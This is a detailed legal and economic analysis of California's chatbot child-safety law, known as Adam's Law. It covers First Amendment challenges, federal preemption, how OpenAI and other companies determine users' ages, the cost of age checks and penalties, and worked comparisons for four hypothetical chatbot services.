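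Supporters can reply that an age signal reveals very little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "non-identifying", and companies such as Discord already estimate most users' ages without one. A chatbot operator may know a user's job, illnesses and marital problems, so learning that she is over 18 adds almost nothing to what it knows about her.

That reply is strong for chatbots but weak for EFF's dictionary app, which may otherwise have no information about its user. It also depends on the signal replacing more intrusive methods, which the Act doesn't guarantee, because an operator must still act on clear and convincing information in its own records that contradicts the signal. An operator that relied on signals and didn't search conversations for clues about age would give users most of the privacy that supporters describe, but would miss more teenagers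 who use a parent's device.

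## How each route would fare under the First Amendment and federal law

No company or trade group appears to have sued over Adam's Law by late November 2026. Nobody appears to have challenged the Digital Age Assurance Act either, perhaps because large technology companies backed it, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*. A challenge to either route would probably rest on the First Amendment, which limits a state's power to restrict speech or access to it. Federal courts have ruled on several laws with similar parts, including a California law that offers almost the same choice.

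### Cases on the social media laws

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued over SB 976 in November 2024. Judge Edward Davila, of the federal district court in San Jose, declined to rule on the law's age checks until the Attorney General issued regulations. He wrote that adults might be reluctant to provide photo identification, but that a check "that runs in the background may discourage few if any adults", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal court partially blocks California law requiring social media age verification*. But he blocked a requirement that platforms disclose how many minors use them.

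The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed in September 2025 that the claim about age checks was premature, so it did not decide whether the checks are constitutional. The court found that another part of SB 976, which hid "like" counts from minors, was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.

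The Ninth Circuit also held that individual companies had to bring their own claims about personalized feeds. Meta, Google and TikTok sued that November, in cases known as *TikTok v. Bonta*. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges the limits on feeds. In August 2026 Davila refused to block those limits while the cases continue, as Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports.

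The same three companies sued again in early November 2026, this time over AB 1709, the new social media law for children under 16 (Lecher, 2026, in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). They argue that its limits on feeds and autoplay override editorial discretion and parents' choices, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). Even if they win, the standard that Adam's Law borrows from SB 976 would remain.

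### Levels of scrutiny

How hard a state must work to defend a law depends on what the law restricts:

- *Strict scrutiny* applies when a law restricts speech because of its content. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Most laws fail.
- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies when a law burdens speech regardless of content. The law must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Many laws pass.
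- *Rational basis review* applies when a law doesn't restrict speech at all. The state needs only a reasonable justification, and almost every law passes.

A ban on romantic replies depends on what the chatbot says, while a two-hour daily limit doesn't.

How each route fares also depends on the type of lawsuit. In a *facial* challenge, the plaintiff asks a court to strike down a provision for everyone. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the plaintiff must show that the provision's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A plaintiff challenging Adam's Law this way would need evidence on romance apps, homework tutors, general assistants and every other kind of chatbot the law covers. In an *as-applied* challenge, one company or user argues only that the law is unconstitutional in its own case. That is easier to prove, but a win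 protects fewer people.

### The case against age checks

An adult has a right to discuss divorce, religion or sex with a lawful product, and an age check puts a condition on that right. Some adults will refuse the check, and others can't pass it. The check most burdens people who need anonymity, which the Supreme Court has long protected for speakers. NetChoice (2024) argued in its complaint against SB 976 that the government may not impede adults' access to speech while regulating what is acceptable for minors.

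The state's best precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law 6–3. The majority reasoned that because minors have no right to see such material, the burden on adults was only incidental to keeping it from children.

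*Paxton* covers a chatbot that produces sexual material much more clearly than one that helps with essays. Minors have a right to most of what a general assistant says, so the state can't justify age checks for it as a way to keep minors from speech they have no right to. But Adam's Law doesn't require users to prove their age before talking to a chatbot. If the operator admits children, a user who fails the check still gets a more limited chatbot.

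That difference mattered to Judge Milan Smith (2026) in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit's decision on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a children's privacy law. NetChoice had cited *Paxton* to argue that estimating ages burdens speech. Smith replied that the Supreme Court hadn't addressed age estimation in general, especially where it isn't a condition of access. He also quoted the Court's statement that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification".

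Courts elsewhere have begun to accept age checks well beyond pornography, as Masnick and Gellis had feared on the technology blog Techdirt. The Sixth Circuit ruled in June 2026 for an Ohio law that restricts minors' use of social media. Texas has also had some success in defending its app store law, the App Store Accountability Act:

1. A district judge blocked the law on 23 December 2025, according to the National Law Review. He applied strict scrutiny, as Goldman, in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, notes.
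2. The Fifth Circuit (2026) let Texas enforce the law during the appeal. In its order of 4 June it indicated that Texas would probably win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026).
3. The Supreme Court declined on 6 July to disturb that order, in a single sentence.

The Fifth Circuit treated app stores as engaging only in commercial speech, which gets weaker protection, according to *Computer & Communications Industry Ass’n v. Paxton* (2026) by WLF, a legal advocacy group that had filed a brief against that view. The court's reasoning doesn't bind California courts, and it would be hard to apply to a chatbot, since a conversation about grief isn't an offer to sell anything. The reasoning would be more useful in defending the Digital Age Assurance Act, which also regulates app stores but doesn't require proof of age or a parent's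 consent for each download. The Computer & Communications Industry Association challenged a similar Utah law in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah’s App Store Age Gate Law Hit With First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026).

The constitutional risk of determining ages depends heavily on the method. An age signal arrives in the background, so it fits Davila's description of a check that would deter few adults. A browser user who has to scan her face or upload a license has a much stronger claim. The Attorney General's draft rules help the state by forbidding companies to make government identification the only accepted proof of age. EPIC argued from the start of the SB 976 case that the outcome depends on such details. A court will have less reason to postpone the question once the rules are final and companies have begun checking ages.

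### The case against protecting everyone as a minor

Michigan once made it a crime to sell anyone a book that might corrupt young people. Alfred Butler was convicted after he sold such a book to a police officer. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction because the law reduced the state's adults to reading "only what is fit for children".

The all-users route has a similar effect on adults. If an operator chooses it, an adult can't have a romantic conversation with the chatbot, probably not even after proving her age. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill by arguing that it mostly covers abhorrent content that a human adult could be liable for saying to a child. That defense fails for adult users, because flirting with a 40-year-old or praising her too much is usually lawful.

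California can answer that Michigan gave Butler no alternative, while Adam's Law lets an operator offer adults the ordinary product by determining their ages. If a company protects everyone because that is cheaper, the company has chosen to restrict its adult customers, and they can use another chatbot. This answer is good if age checks are cheap and easy to pass. If the checks are so expensive or unpopular that most operators avoid them, the state would have left adults with a child's chatbot almost everywhere.

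A court probably wouldn't treat all the child protections alike. If it regards chatbot output as speech, the likely treatment for adults is roughly this:

| Protection | Likely review | Main difficulty for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time, memory and notifications | Intermediate | Little evidence that these particular limits work |
| Bans on romance, flattery and claims of emotion | Strict | Adults have a right to hear most of this speech |
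| Bans on obscenity and child sexual abuse material | Little or none | Few, since the First Amendment doesn't protect either |
| Notices that the chatbot is an AI | Lenient, as a factual disclosure | Repetition to adults who already know |
| Limits on advertising and data use | Intermediate for advertising, possibly less for data | Rules that go further than privacy requires |

### Whether a chatbot's reply is speech

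If a chatbot's output isn't speech, California could regulate it much as it regulates any other product, and the *Butler* objection would be much weaker.

The Assembly committee's staff lean toward that view. They argue that corporations have speech rights because they convey people's messages, while a language model generates words one at a time without a message that any person chose in advance. They cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, where she suggested that technology may weaken the connection between an AI's actions and the rights of the people behind it. Until a court with authority over the question rules otherwise, staff adopt law professor Cass Sunstein's position that the government can stop an AI "operating on its own".

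Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom disagrees, arguing in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative is a government that decides what AI may say. If chatbot output weren't speech, it would be hard to explain what was wrong with a law that banned chatbots from criticizing the governor.

The committee's sources also support a middle position. Sunstein warned that restrictions on AI can violate the rights of *human beings*, and the Supreme Court has long recognized a right to receive information. An adult who wants to receive a chatbot's output can rely on that right without claiming that the chatbot has rights. The committee also quotes Volokh and colleagues, who think people may be speaking through a model when they carefully shape its output to reflect their own views. Companies that write detailed rules for their models'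 values and personality could use that argument.

The Florida ruling on Character.AI leaves open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after developing a romantic relationship with one of the company's chatbots, sued for wrongful death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected the company's First Amendment defense and let the case proceed as a product liability claim, but she said only that she wasn't prepared to call the output speech at that early stage. She also allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

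Davila's August ruling on social media feeds may be more useful to California. He found that the companies hadn't shown that their feeds were expressive, because the feeds relied on algorithms that predict what will engage each user. A state lawyer could make the same argument about a companion chatbot trained to keep people talking. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt that the Supreme Court in *Moody* deliberately left such feeds for a later case. The comparison is also imperfect because a feed arranges other people's posts, whereas a chatbot writes sentences with ideas in them.

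Other cases may produce clearer rulings. A widow is disputing OpenAI's First Amendment defense in a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in photographs. Until an appeals court decides, both operators and the Attorney General would be unwise to assume that a chatbot's replies have no First Amendment protection. The right to receive information seems the most likely basis for that protection.

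### Whether the choice saves the law

A law that makes people choose between two unconstitutional options is still unconstitutional. For example, a state couldn't order newspapers to either publish their subscribers' names or print nothing unsuitable for children, and then defend the order by saying that editors had a choice.

But California doesn't have to defend both routes equally well. If the state could lawfully order every operator to take one route, offering a second wouldn't normally make the law harder to defend. The law therefore stands if at least one route is both constitutional and realistic for operators to take.

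The Supreme Court has ruled against two laws with this structure. The law it struck down in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) restricted indecent material online but gave websites a defense if they checked ages with a credit card or adult identification number. The law it kept blocked in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) had similar defenses. Those defenses weren't enough to save either law, partly because age checks were then impractical for many websites. The majority in *Paxton* distinguished both cases and stressed how much the internet had changed. California would need to show that age checks are now practical for chatbots, which is easier for apps with an age signal than for websites without one.

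The closest precedent concerns the Design Code's similar choice and favors the state more. A district judge blocked the provision that offers the choice, but in March 2026 Smith and two colleagues reversed that part of the injunction. Smith pointed out that a company could avoid age estimation by protecting everyone, and told the lower court to consider how that option affects any burden on speech. EPIC celebrated the decision in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*.

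Smith emphasized that companies that took the second option under the Design Code could "publish any content they would like", because that option required only data and privacy protections. Adam's Law is harder to defend in this important respect, because its second option also restricts what a chatbot may say. Companies that choose it avoid the burden of age checks but face limits on speech instead.

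The reversal was also limited. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge without enough evidence about how the provision worked across different businesses, so the Ninth Circuit did not hold that the choice was constitutional. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) says NetChoice failed to meet the demanding standard for facial relief.

The choice would therefore probably help California defeat a facial challenge, but less so against particular plaintiffs:

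- *A general assistant with an app* can use age signals, which burden adults very little. Its challenge would probably fail.
- *A romance service on the web* can't realistically protect everyone as a minor, because its product consists of replies that the law bars. For this company age checks are effectively mandatory. If its material is sexual, though, *Paxton* makes them easy to defend. A service that offers chaste romance has the better case.
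- *A web-based support chatbot for abuse victims* may need anonymous users and long conversations. Determining ages would cost it the first, and protecting everyone would cost it the second. If the definition of a companion chatbot covers it, this service might be the most sympathetic plaintiff.

A court that rejected one route would have to decide whether the other could stand alone. Every operator would have to determine ages if only that route survived, whereas if only the all-users route survived, every adult would get a chatbot restricted for minors, and the *Butler* objection would be almost unanswerable. The June version of the bill had a clause meant to preserve the rest of the law if a court struck down part of it, but courts also ask whether the legislature would have passed the remainder by itself. The legislature would probably have accepted mandatory age determination, since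 that was the bill's only option until committee staff proposed another.

### Vague terms and compelled risk reports

A law can also fail because companies can't tell what it forbids. Smith upheld the part of the injunction blocking the Design Code's rules on using data in ways that are "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being or not in children's "best interests". The state had offered extreme examples, such as connecting a child with an abuser, but the judges thought the terms might also cover lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. They also worried that a company with millions of young users could be liable for upsetting one unusually sensitive child.

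Adam's Law avoids some of these problems. Its risk assessment covers "severe" psychological harm to "a reasonable child", which excludes hurt feelings and doesn't depend on the most sensitive user. The ban on excessive flattery is more open to challenge because the law doesn't define "excessive". The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, warned that the broader ban in an earlier draft invited censorship and might violate the First Amendment.

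The duty to assess risks faces a separate objection. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that the Design Code probably violated the First Amendment by requiring companies to report on risks to children, because the reports made them form and express opinions about content or proxies for it. Assessing how a chatbot's replies might harm children looks similar if those replies are speech. The state could respond that it is requiring a product safety test.

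If a court struck down that duty, operators would have fewer obligations when they admit children and less incentive to turn them away. The default limits and output bans would remain, so the choice between the two routes would still matter.

### Federal law

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called *preemption*. NetChoice tried three arguments based on federal power against the Design Code, and the district court found all three unlikely to succeed, partly because the parties had argued them so briefly. None looks especially strong against Adam's Law:

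- *Section 230* of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. A chatbot's operator supplies the system that writes the replies, so it would struggle to call them someone else's content.
- *COPPA* forbids states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with it. The Ninth Circuit held in *Jones v. Google* (2023) that state rules which match COPPA's requirements aren't inconsistent. COPPA also leaves states more room to protect teenagers, whom it doesn't cover.
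- *The Commerce Clause* limits state laws that unduly burden interstate trade. Adam's Law applies to chatbots available to users in California, wherever the operator is based, but states regulate out-of-state sellers' products in much the same way.

The executive branch has been openly hostile to state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court. In the same order, he asked advisers to draft a federal statute that would preempt many of these laws, but not those on child safety.

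The order didn't displace any state law, since a president can't repeal a state statute. Its exception for child safety applies to the proposed legislation and doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over a law like California's. But the department would look inconsistent if it challenged protections that the president had asked Congress to leave alone.

Only Congress could override Adam's Law without a court finding it unconstitutional or in conflict with existing federal law. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have done so. If it does, and includes an exception for child safety, the wording could affect the two routes differently. An exception for laws that protect minors would clearly cover an operator's duties toward users it has identified as children, but an operator that protects all users as minors could argue that the exception doesn't cover limits on its adult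 users.

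## Choosing a route: company practice, costs and worked cases

Operators will probably have to choose a route before any court rules on either one. The largest companies give teenagers a different chatbot from adults, so they are already closer to determining ages than to protecting everyone as a minor. Smaller operators have a more open choice, which depends mostly on how many of their users are minors, how many adults would leave, and what a mistake could cost in penalties and lawsuits.

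### How the main services sort users

OpenAI has the most developed system. In January 2026 it began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). When the estimate is uncertain, the system does not default to treating the user as an adult, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar*.

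OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Since 18 August, OpenAI has automatically placed users in this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that it has more frequent break reminders, warnings before a user uploads a sensitive image, and changes intended to reduce emotional dependence.

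An adult who is mistakenly placed in the teen version can verify her age through Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Always requiring both in California would conflict with the draft rule against making identification the only way to prove age. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, users in some places must verify their age before they can continue at all.

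OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an error rate for age prediction, so outsiders can't tell how many teenagers it misses or how many adults it restricts.

The system resembles the age-determination route, but OpenAI would have to adapt it. In the app, a prediction that a user is under 18 would override an adult signal only if clear and convincing information supported it. Even without such information, OpenAI could still give that user the teen version, since Adam's Law doesn't forbid operators from applying protections for minors to adults. In a browser, a new account with no history wouldn't support a finding that the user is an adult.

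The teen version may need changes too. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, parental controls that OpenAI announced in 2025 let parents disable memory and chat history. Adam's Law instead keeps the chatbot's memory off for children under 16 unless a parent turns it on.

Correctly identifying a user as a teenager also helps only if the protections work. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) described tests by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, talked for 15 minutes about harming herself without triggering an alert to the parent. Other conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder lasted up to an hour and also triggered no alert. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported that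 the group concluded the product poses an "unacceptable risk" to children.

Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, but the failures it describes are specific and easy for others to test. These failures wouldn't necessarily violate Adam's Law, because the duty to act on an imminent threat starts only when the operator "determines" that one exists, and a direct connection to the 988 crisis line can replace an alert. Still, it would be hard to argue that a protocol that rarely recognizes a threat mitigates "any material risk" of content promoting suicide.

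Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, chose to exclude minors. It announced the ban and age verification in October 2025, after several lawsuits, including one over the death of Sewell Setzer III.

The committee's account of other companies shows a third approach, in which parents or users switch protections on:

- *Meta* offers parents summaries of their teenagers' chats, restrictions on sensitive topics, limits on which chatbots teenagers can use, and daily time limits.
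- *Google* has stricter content policies for teenagers who use Gemini, its chatbot, and gives new teenage users lessons on responsible use.
- *xAI* has a Kids Mode for Grok, with content filters and a PIN that stops children from turning them off.

Kids Mode doesn't determine anyone's age, so it wouldn't satisfy section 21811 by itself. Anthropic's terms limited its chatbot Claude to adults in 2025, but terms of service don't count as an age check under the draft rules either.

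Protections that are on by default reach many more children. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions on its teen social media accounts, according to Evergreen Economics' *Economic Impact Analysis of Proposed Regulations* (2026). Those users needed a parent's approval to change the settings, so the figure doesn't show that they liked the restrictions.

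As of late November 2026, none of these companies appears to have announced which route it will take in California. OpenAI's choice is the easiest to guess because the company helped propose the ballot measure that supplied much of the law's framework and has since built a separate product for teenagers.

### What age checks cost

The best public figures come from Evergreen Economics, a consulting firm that studied the draft social media rules for the Attorney General. It took its prices from New York's analysis of a similar law:

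| Step | Price |
|---|---|
| Face scan | $0.05 to $0.15 per user |
| Document check | $0.08 to $0.15 per user |
| Appeal | $6.25 per appeal |

Larger platforms pay less per check. Utah's estimate for its own law has a wider range, from $0.05 to $0.45 per completed attempt.

Evergreen assumed that an operator without an age signal would scan every user's face, then send 18% of users to a document check. For a website with about 518,000 accounts in California, the first-year cost came to $82,707, or 16 cents per account. Face scans made up $41,104 of this, document checks $8,591 and appeals $33,012.

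Appeals are therefore 40% of the cost, although only about 1% of users file one. They could easily cost more. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, $6.25 per appeal pays for seven and a half minutes, in which she has to evaluate everything the user submitted, decide in good faith and explain the decision in writing. If each appeal took half an hour, the website's total cost would more than double, to about $182,000.

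The California Department of Justice cites Evergreen's most reassuring result, that the rules would add less than 0.5% to operators' annual compliance spending. That figure shouldn't be used for Adam's Law. Evergreen divided $5.7 million in new costs by $1.2 billion, its estimate of what about 200 social media operators already spend complying with all regulations. It counted only the costs the rules add, not those of the social media statute itself, which include lost advertising revenue. It also assumed that only two of the 200 operators lack an app. Chatbots are easy to offer through a browser alone, so a larger share of their operators may have no age signal.

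The percentage also doesn't reflect differences in company size. Evergreen estimated existing compliance spending at 1.34% of wages. At that rate, a startup with ten employees who each earn $150,000 would spend about $20,000 a year, and the website's $82,707 would be about four times that.

Losing users can cost more than checking their ages. If an adult user brings in $20 a year and one adult in 100 gives up at the age check, the operator loses 20 cents per adult, more than the 16 cents it pays for the checks. Protecting all users as minors avoids most checks but drives away adults who dislike the limits.

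Let *c* be the cost of checks per adult, *v* the yearly revenue from an adult, *a* the share of adults who leave because of the check, and *b* the share who leave because of the child protections. Determining ages costs less than protecting all users as minors when *c* + *av* is less than *bv*, or when *b* − *a* is greater than *c*/*v*. With a cost of 16 cents and revenue of $20, *c*/*v* is 0.8%. Determining ages then costs less if the child protections would drive away at least one more adult in 100 than the check would.

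### Penalties and family suits

A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of Adam's Law, and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently left memory on for 200 children, the maximum would be $1 million. It would be $2 million if the operator had also left their time limits off and a court counted that as a separate violation. Local prosecutors' offices keep the penalties they win, which gives them a reason to bring cases. Among public prosecutors, only the Attorney General can seek an injunction.

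Families can sue over fewer provisions, as the text on GovBuddy shows:

| Violation | Public prosecutor | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Neither determining ages nor protecting everyone (21811) | Yes | No |
| Risk assessment and published policies (21812(a) to (c)) | Yes | No |
| Crisis protocol, safeguards, default limits, AI notices and barred outputs (21812(d)(1) to (5)) | Yes | Yes, if the child suffered actual harm |
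| Clear interface and public incident reporting (21812(d)(6) and (7)) | Yes | No |
| Notices and records after self-harm, data limits, audits (21812.5 to 21814) | Yes | No |

A family that claims financial harm must show more than $1,000 per child, and one that claims emotional harm must show "serious emotional distress". The family can recover actual damages and legal fees and ask the court for an injunction. The June version of the bill also listed punitive damages, but the final text doesn't.

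These limits apply only to suits under Adam's Law. Section 21817 leaves other remedies in place, so parents can still sue for wrongful death or over a defective product, as Adam Raine's parents did. Those suits may be the larger risk for an operator whose chatbot contributes to a death.

### Why a missed minor isn't automatically a violation

Suppose Leo, who is 16, passes a face scan that meets the state's standard, and the operator gives him the adult product. The operator has complied with section 21811, because that section sets out how to determine age and doesn't require every result to be correct. In its explanation of the draft rules, the California Department of Justice accepts that a reasonable determination can be inaccurate or based on false data. The operator would no longer comply if it then ignored information that Leo is a minor.

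Civil penalties also require negligence or intent. An operator that chose a sound method, ran it properly and followed up on reports would probably not owe any.

A suit by Leo's parents is harder to predict. Section 21812(d) requires default limits for a "child user", and the law defines a child by actual age, whatever the operator believes. The provision on family suits doesn't mention negligence. The parents could therefore argue that the operator violated the law by not giving Leo the default limits, even if nobody was careless.

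The operator would reply that section 21811 would serve little purpose if a company could follow it exactly and still be liable for each wrong result. That seems the better reading, but a court could reasonably disagree. An operator that excludes children has a stronger argument, because section 21812(d) applies only to operators that determine age and then allow child users.

If Leo got past the check because his phone sent an adult signal, the operator might also invoke the good-faith defense in the Digital Age Assurance Act. Under the Act as passed in 2025, only operating system providers and app stores had that defense for erroneous signals, so a chatbot operator would have to rely on any protection the 2026 amendments give developers. It would also have to persuade a court that the defense applies to Adam's Law. Section 21811 offers some support, since operators are to determine age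 "pursuant to" the Act, but Adam's Law has its own penalties and no good-faith clause. A court could easily limit the defense to liability under the Act.

The operator would hardly need the defense against a prosecutor, since relying on the signal the law told it to use is difficult to call negligent. The defense would matter most in a family's lawsuit, but it is least certain to apply there. The defense wouldn't help an operator that had clear and convincing information about Leo's real age, or one whose chatbot encouraged a known 16-year-old to harm himself.

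### Four hypothetical services

The four cases below use Evergreen's prices but invented audiences and revenue. An operator with real figures should substitute them.

| Service | Users in California | Minors | Access | Yearly revenue per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper | 50,000 | 60% | Browser only | $20 |
| General assistant | 10,000,000 | 8% | Apps and website | $30 |
| Romantic companion | 300,000 | 5% | Apps and website | $120 |
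| Character chat | 1,000,000 | 40% | Mostly apps | $40 |

### A browser-only homework helper

This company should first check whether the law covers its product. A tutor that discusses only algebra might fall outside the definition of a companion chatbot. In this example, the tutor also asks students about their day and remembers the answers, so the law probably covers it.

The company gets no age signals, so it would have to check everyone to determine ages. At 15 cents each, 50,000 face scans would cost $7,500. By Evergreen's estimates, publishing a description of the method and documenting a protocol against circumvention would cost each operator another $5,490. The total would be $12,990 before any document checks or appeals. Of the people scanned, 30,000 are minors who would get the child protections anyway.

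The checks therefore cover their cost only if they keep at least 650 of the 20,000 adults (about 3%) from leaving. If 2% of adults gave up at the check, that minimum would rise to 1,050.

Protecting all users as minors is the better route for a tutoring chatbot. Few students need more than two hours of tutoring a day, and tutoring doesn't require flirting. The law restricts memory but allows a chatbot to keep information it needs for user preferences, "including, but not limited to, educational settings". The tutor could probably remember that a student takes Algebra II and likes worked examples, though not what she said about her parents. The company would also have to build parental controls and a crisis protocol, but it needs those on either route unless it turns away most of its customers.

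The answer would change if many of the adults were college students who study with the tutor for four hours a night, which the company can check in its usage logs. Offering an app would also affect the choice, because the company would then have to request age signals and would learn which users are under 13.

### A general assistant with apps and a website

Suppose 8 million of the assistant's users have the app and send a signal, while 2 million use only a browser. At the lowest prices, scanning the browser users costs $100,000. Document checks for 18% of them cost $28,800, and appeals from 1% cost $125,000, for a total of $253,800.

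If the operator protected all users as minors, it could use signals to lift the default limits for most adults. But it would probably still have to block the barred outputs for all 9.2 million adults, including attempts to diagnose or treat a user. If 3% of adults left because the assistant wouldn't assess their symptoms, the operator would lose $8.3 million a year, about 33 times the cost of the checks.

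*Determining ages and admitting children is the better route.* Browser users who don't want an age check could keep the child version, if the law allows an operator to combine the two routes. They would be no worse off than if the operator protected all users as minors. The draft rules also accept behavioral signals, so a system like OpenAI's might identify many long-standing users as adults without a visible check.

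The answer could change if a court required every browser user to complete an age check before using the assistant, because some adults would leave. Protecting everyone would become cheaper if more than about one in seven browser-only adults left.

### A romantic companion for adults

This company can't treat every user as a minor, because the law would then bar the replies its customers pay for. It should determine users' ages and exclude minors, which would also free it from most of the law's other duties.

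Checking all 300,000 users at 16 cents each would cost $48,000. If a tenth of the 285,000 adults refused the check, the company would lose $3.4 million a year. It will therefore be tempted to rely on age signals wherever it can and to choose the least demanding check for everyone else.

That would be a mistake for this product. If a tenth of the 15,000 minors got through, 1,500 children would be in romantic conversations with a chatbot. A prosecutor who proved that the age checks were negligent could seek up to $7.5 million, and a single wrongful death suit could cost more than the lost subscriptions. The company would do better to add a check for users whose conversations suggest they are minors, even if their phones send an adult signal.

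A high refusal rate wouldn't make protecting all users as minors the better route, since the company would have nothing left to sell. That would change only if most customers turned out to want a friend rather than a romantic partner, in which case the company could drop the romance and compare the routes again.

### A character-chat service popular with teenagers

The company has three realistic options here, because it could also exclude minors, as Character.AI did. This example assumes that a minor brings in $10 a year and that a quarter of the users given the child protections leave. It also assumes that the company uses a face scan followed by a document check. With the invented error rates from the earlier example, these checks together miss 14.5% of minors and misjudge 2% of adults.

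| | Minors excluded | Minors admitted with protections | Everyone protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $24.1 million | $27.0 million | $21.0 million |
| Minors who get the full adult product | 58,000 | 58,000 | None |
| Adults locked out or restricted | 12,000 | 12,000 | 600,000 |

The age check would probably miss more minors if the company excluded them, since teenagers try harder to get around a check that shuts them out. Those who succeeded would have no time limits or parental controls.

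Treating every user as a minor is safest for the teenagers, but it would make the product worse for adults. The law bars a chatbot from claiming to be human or capable of emotion, and the company couldn't be sure whether a fictional detective may say he misses his wife. Any restriction it adopted to be safe would also apply to 600,000 adults.

*Determining ages and admitting teenagers is only narrowly better.* It brings in $6 million more a year than protecting everyone. But if a prosecutor proved negligence toward all 58,000 missed minors, the maximum penalty for a single violation would be $290 million. A 2% yearly chance of that penalty would cancel out the extra revenue. The chance should be much lower for a company that tests its checks and acts on signs that a user is a minor, and courts needn't impose the maximum.

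The fact most likely to change this answer is the true share of the service's teenagers who pass as adults. The company could estimate it by choosing a random sample of users who passed as adults and offering them a reward for completing a stricter check. If a third of its minors were passing, the company would know that its method was failing, and continuing to rely on that method would start to look negligent or even intentional. The company should then protect all users as minors until it had a better check.
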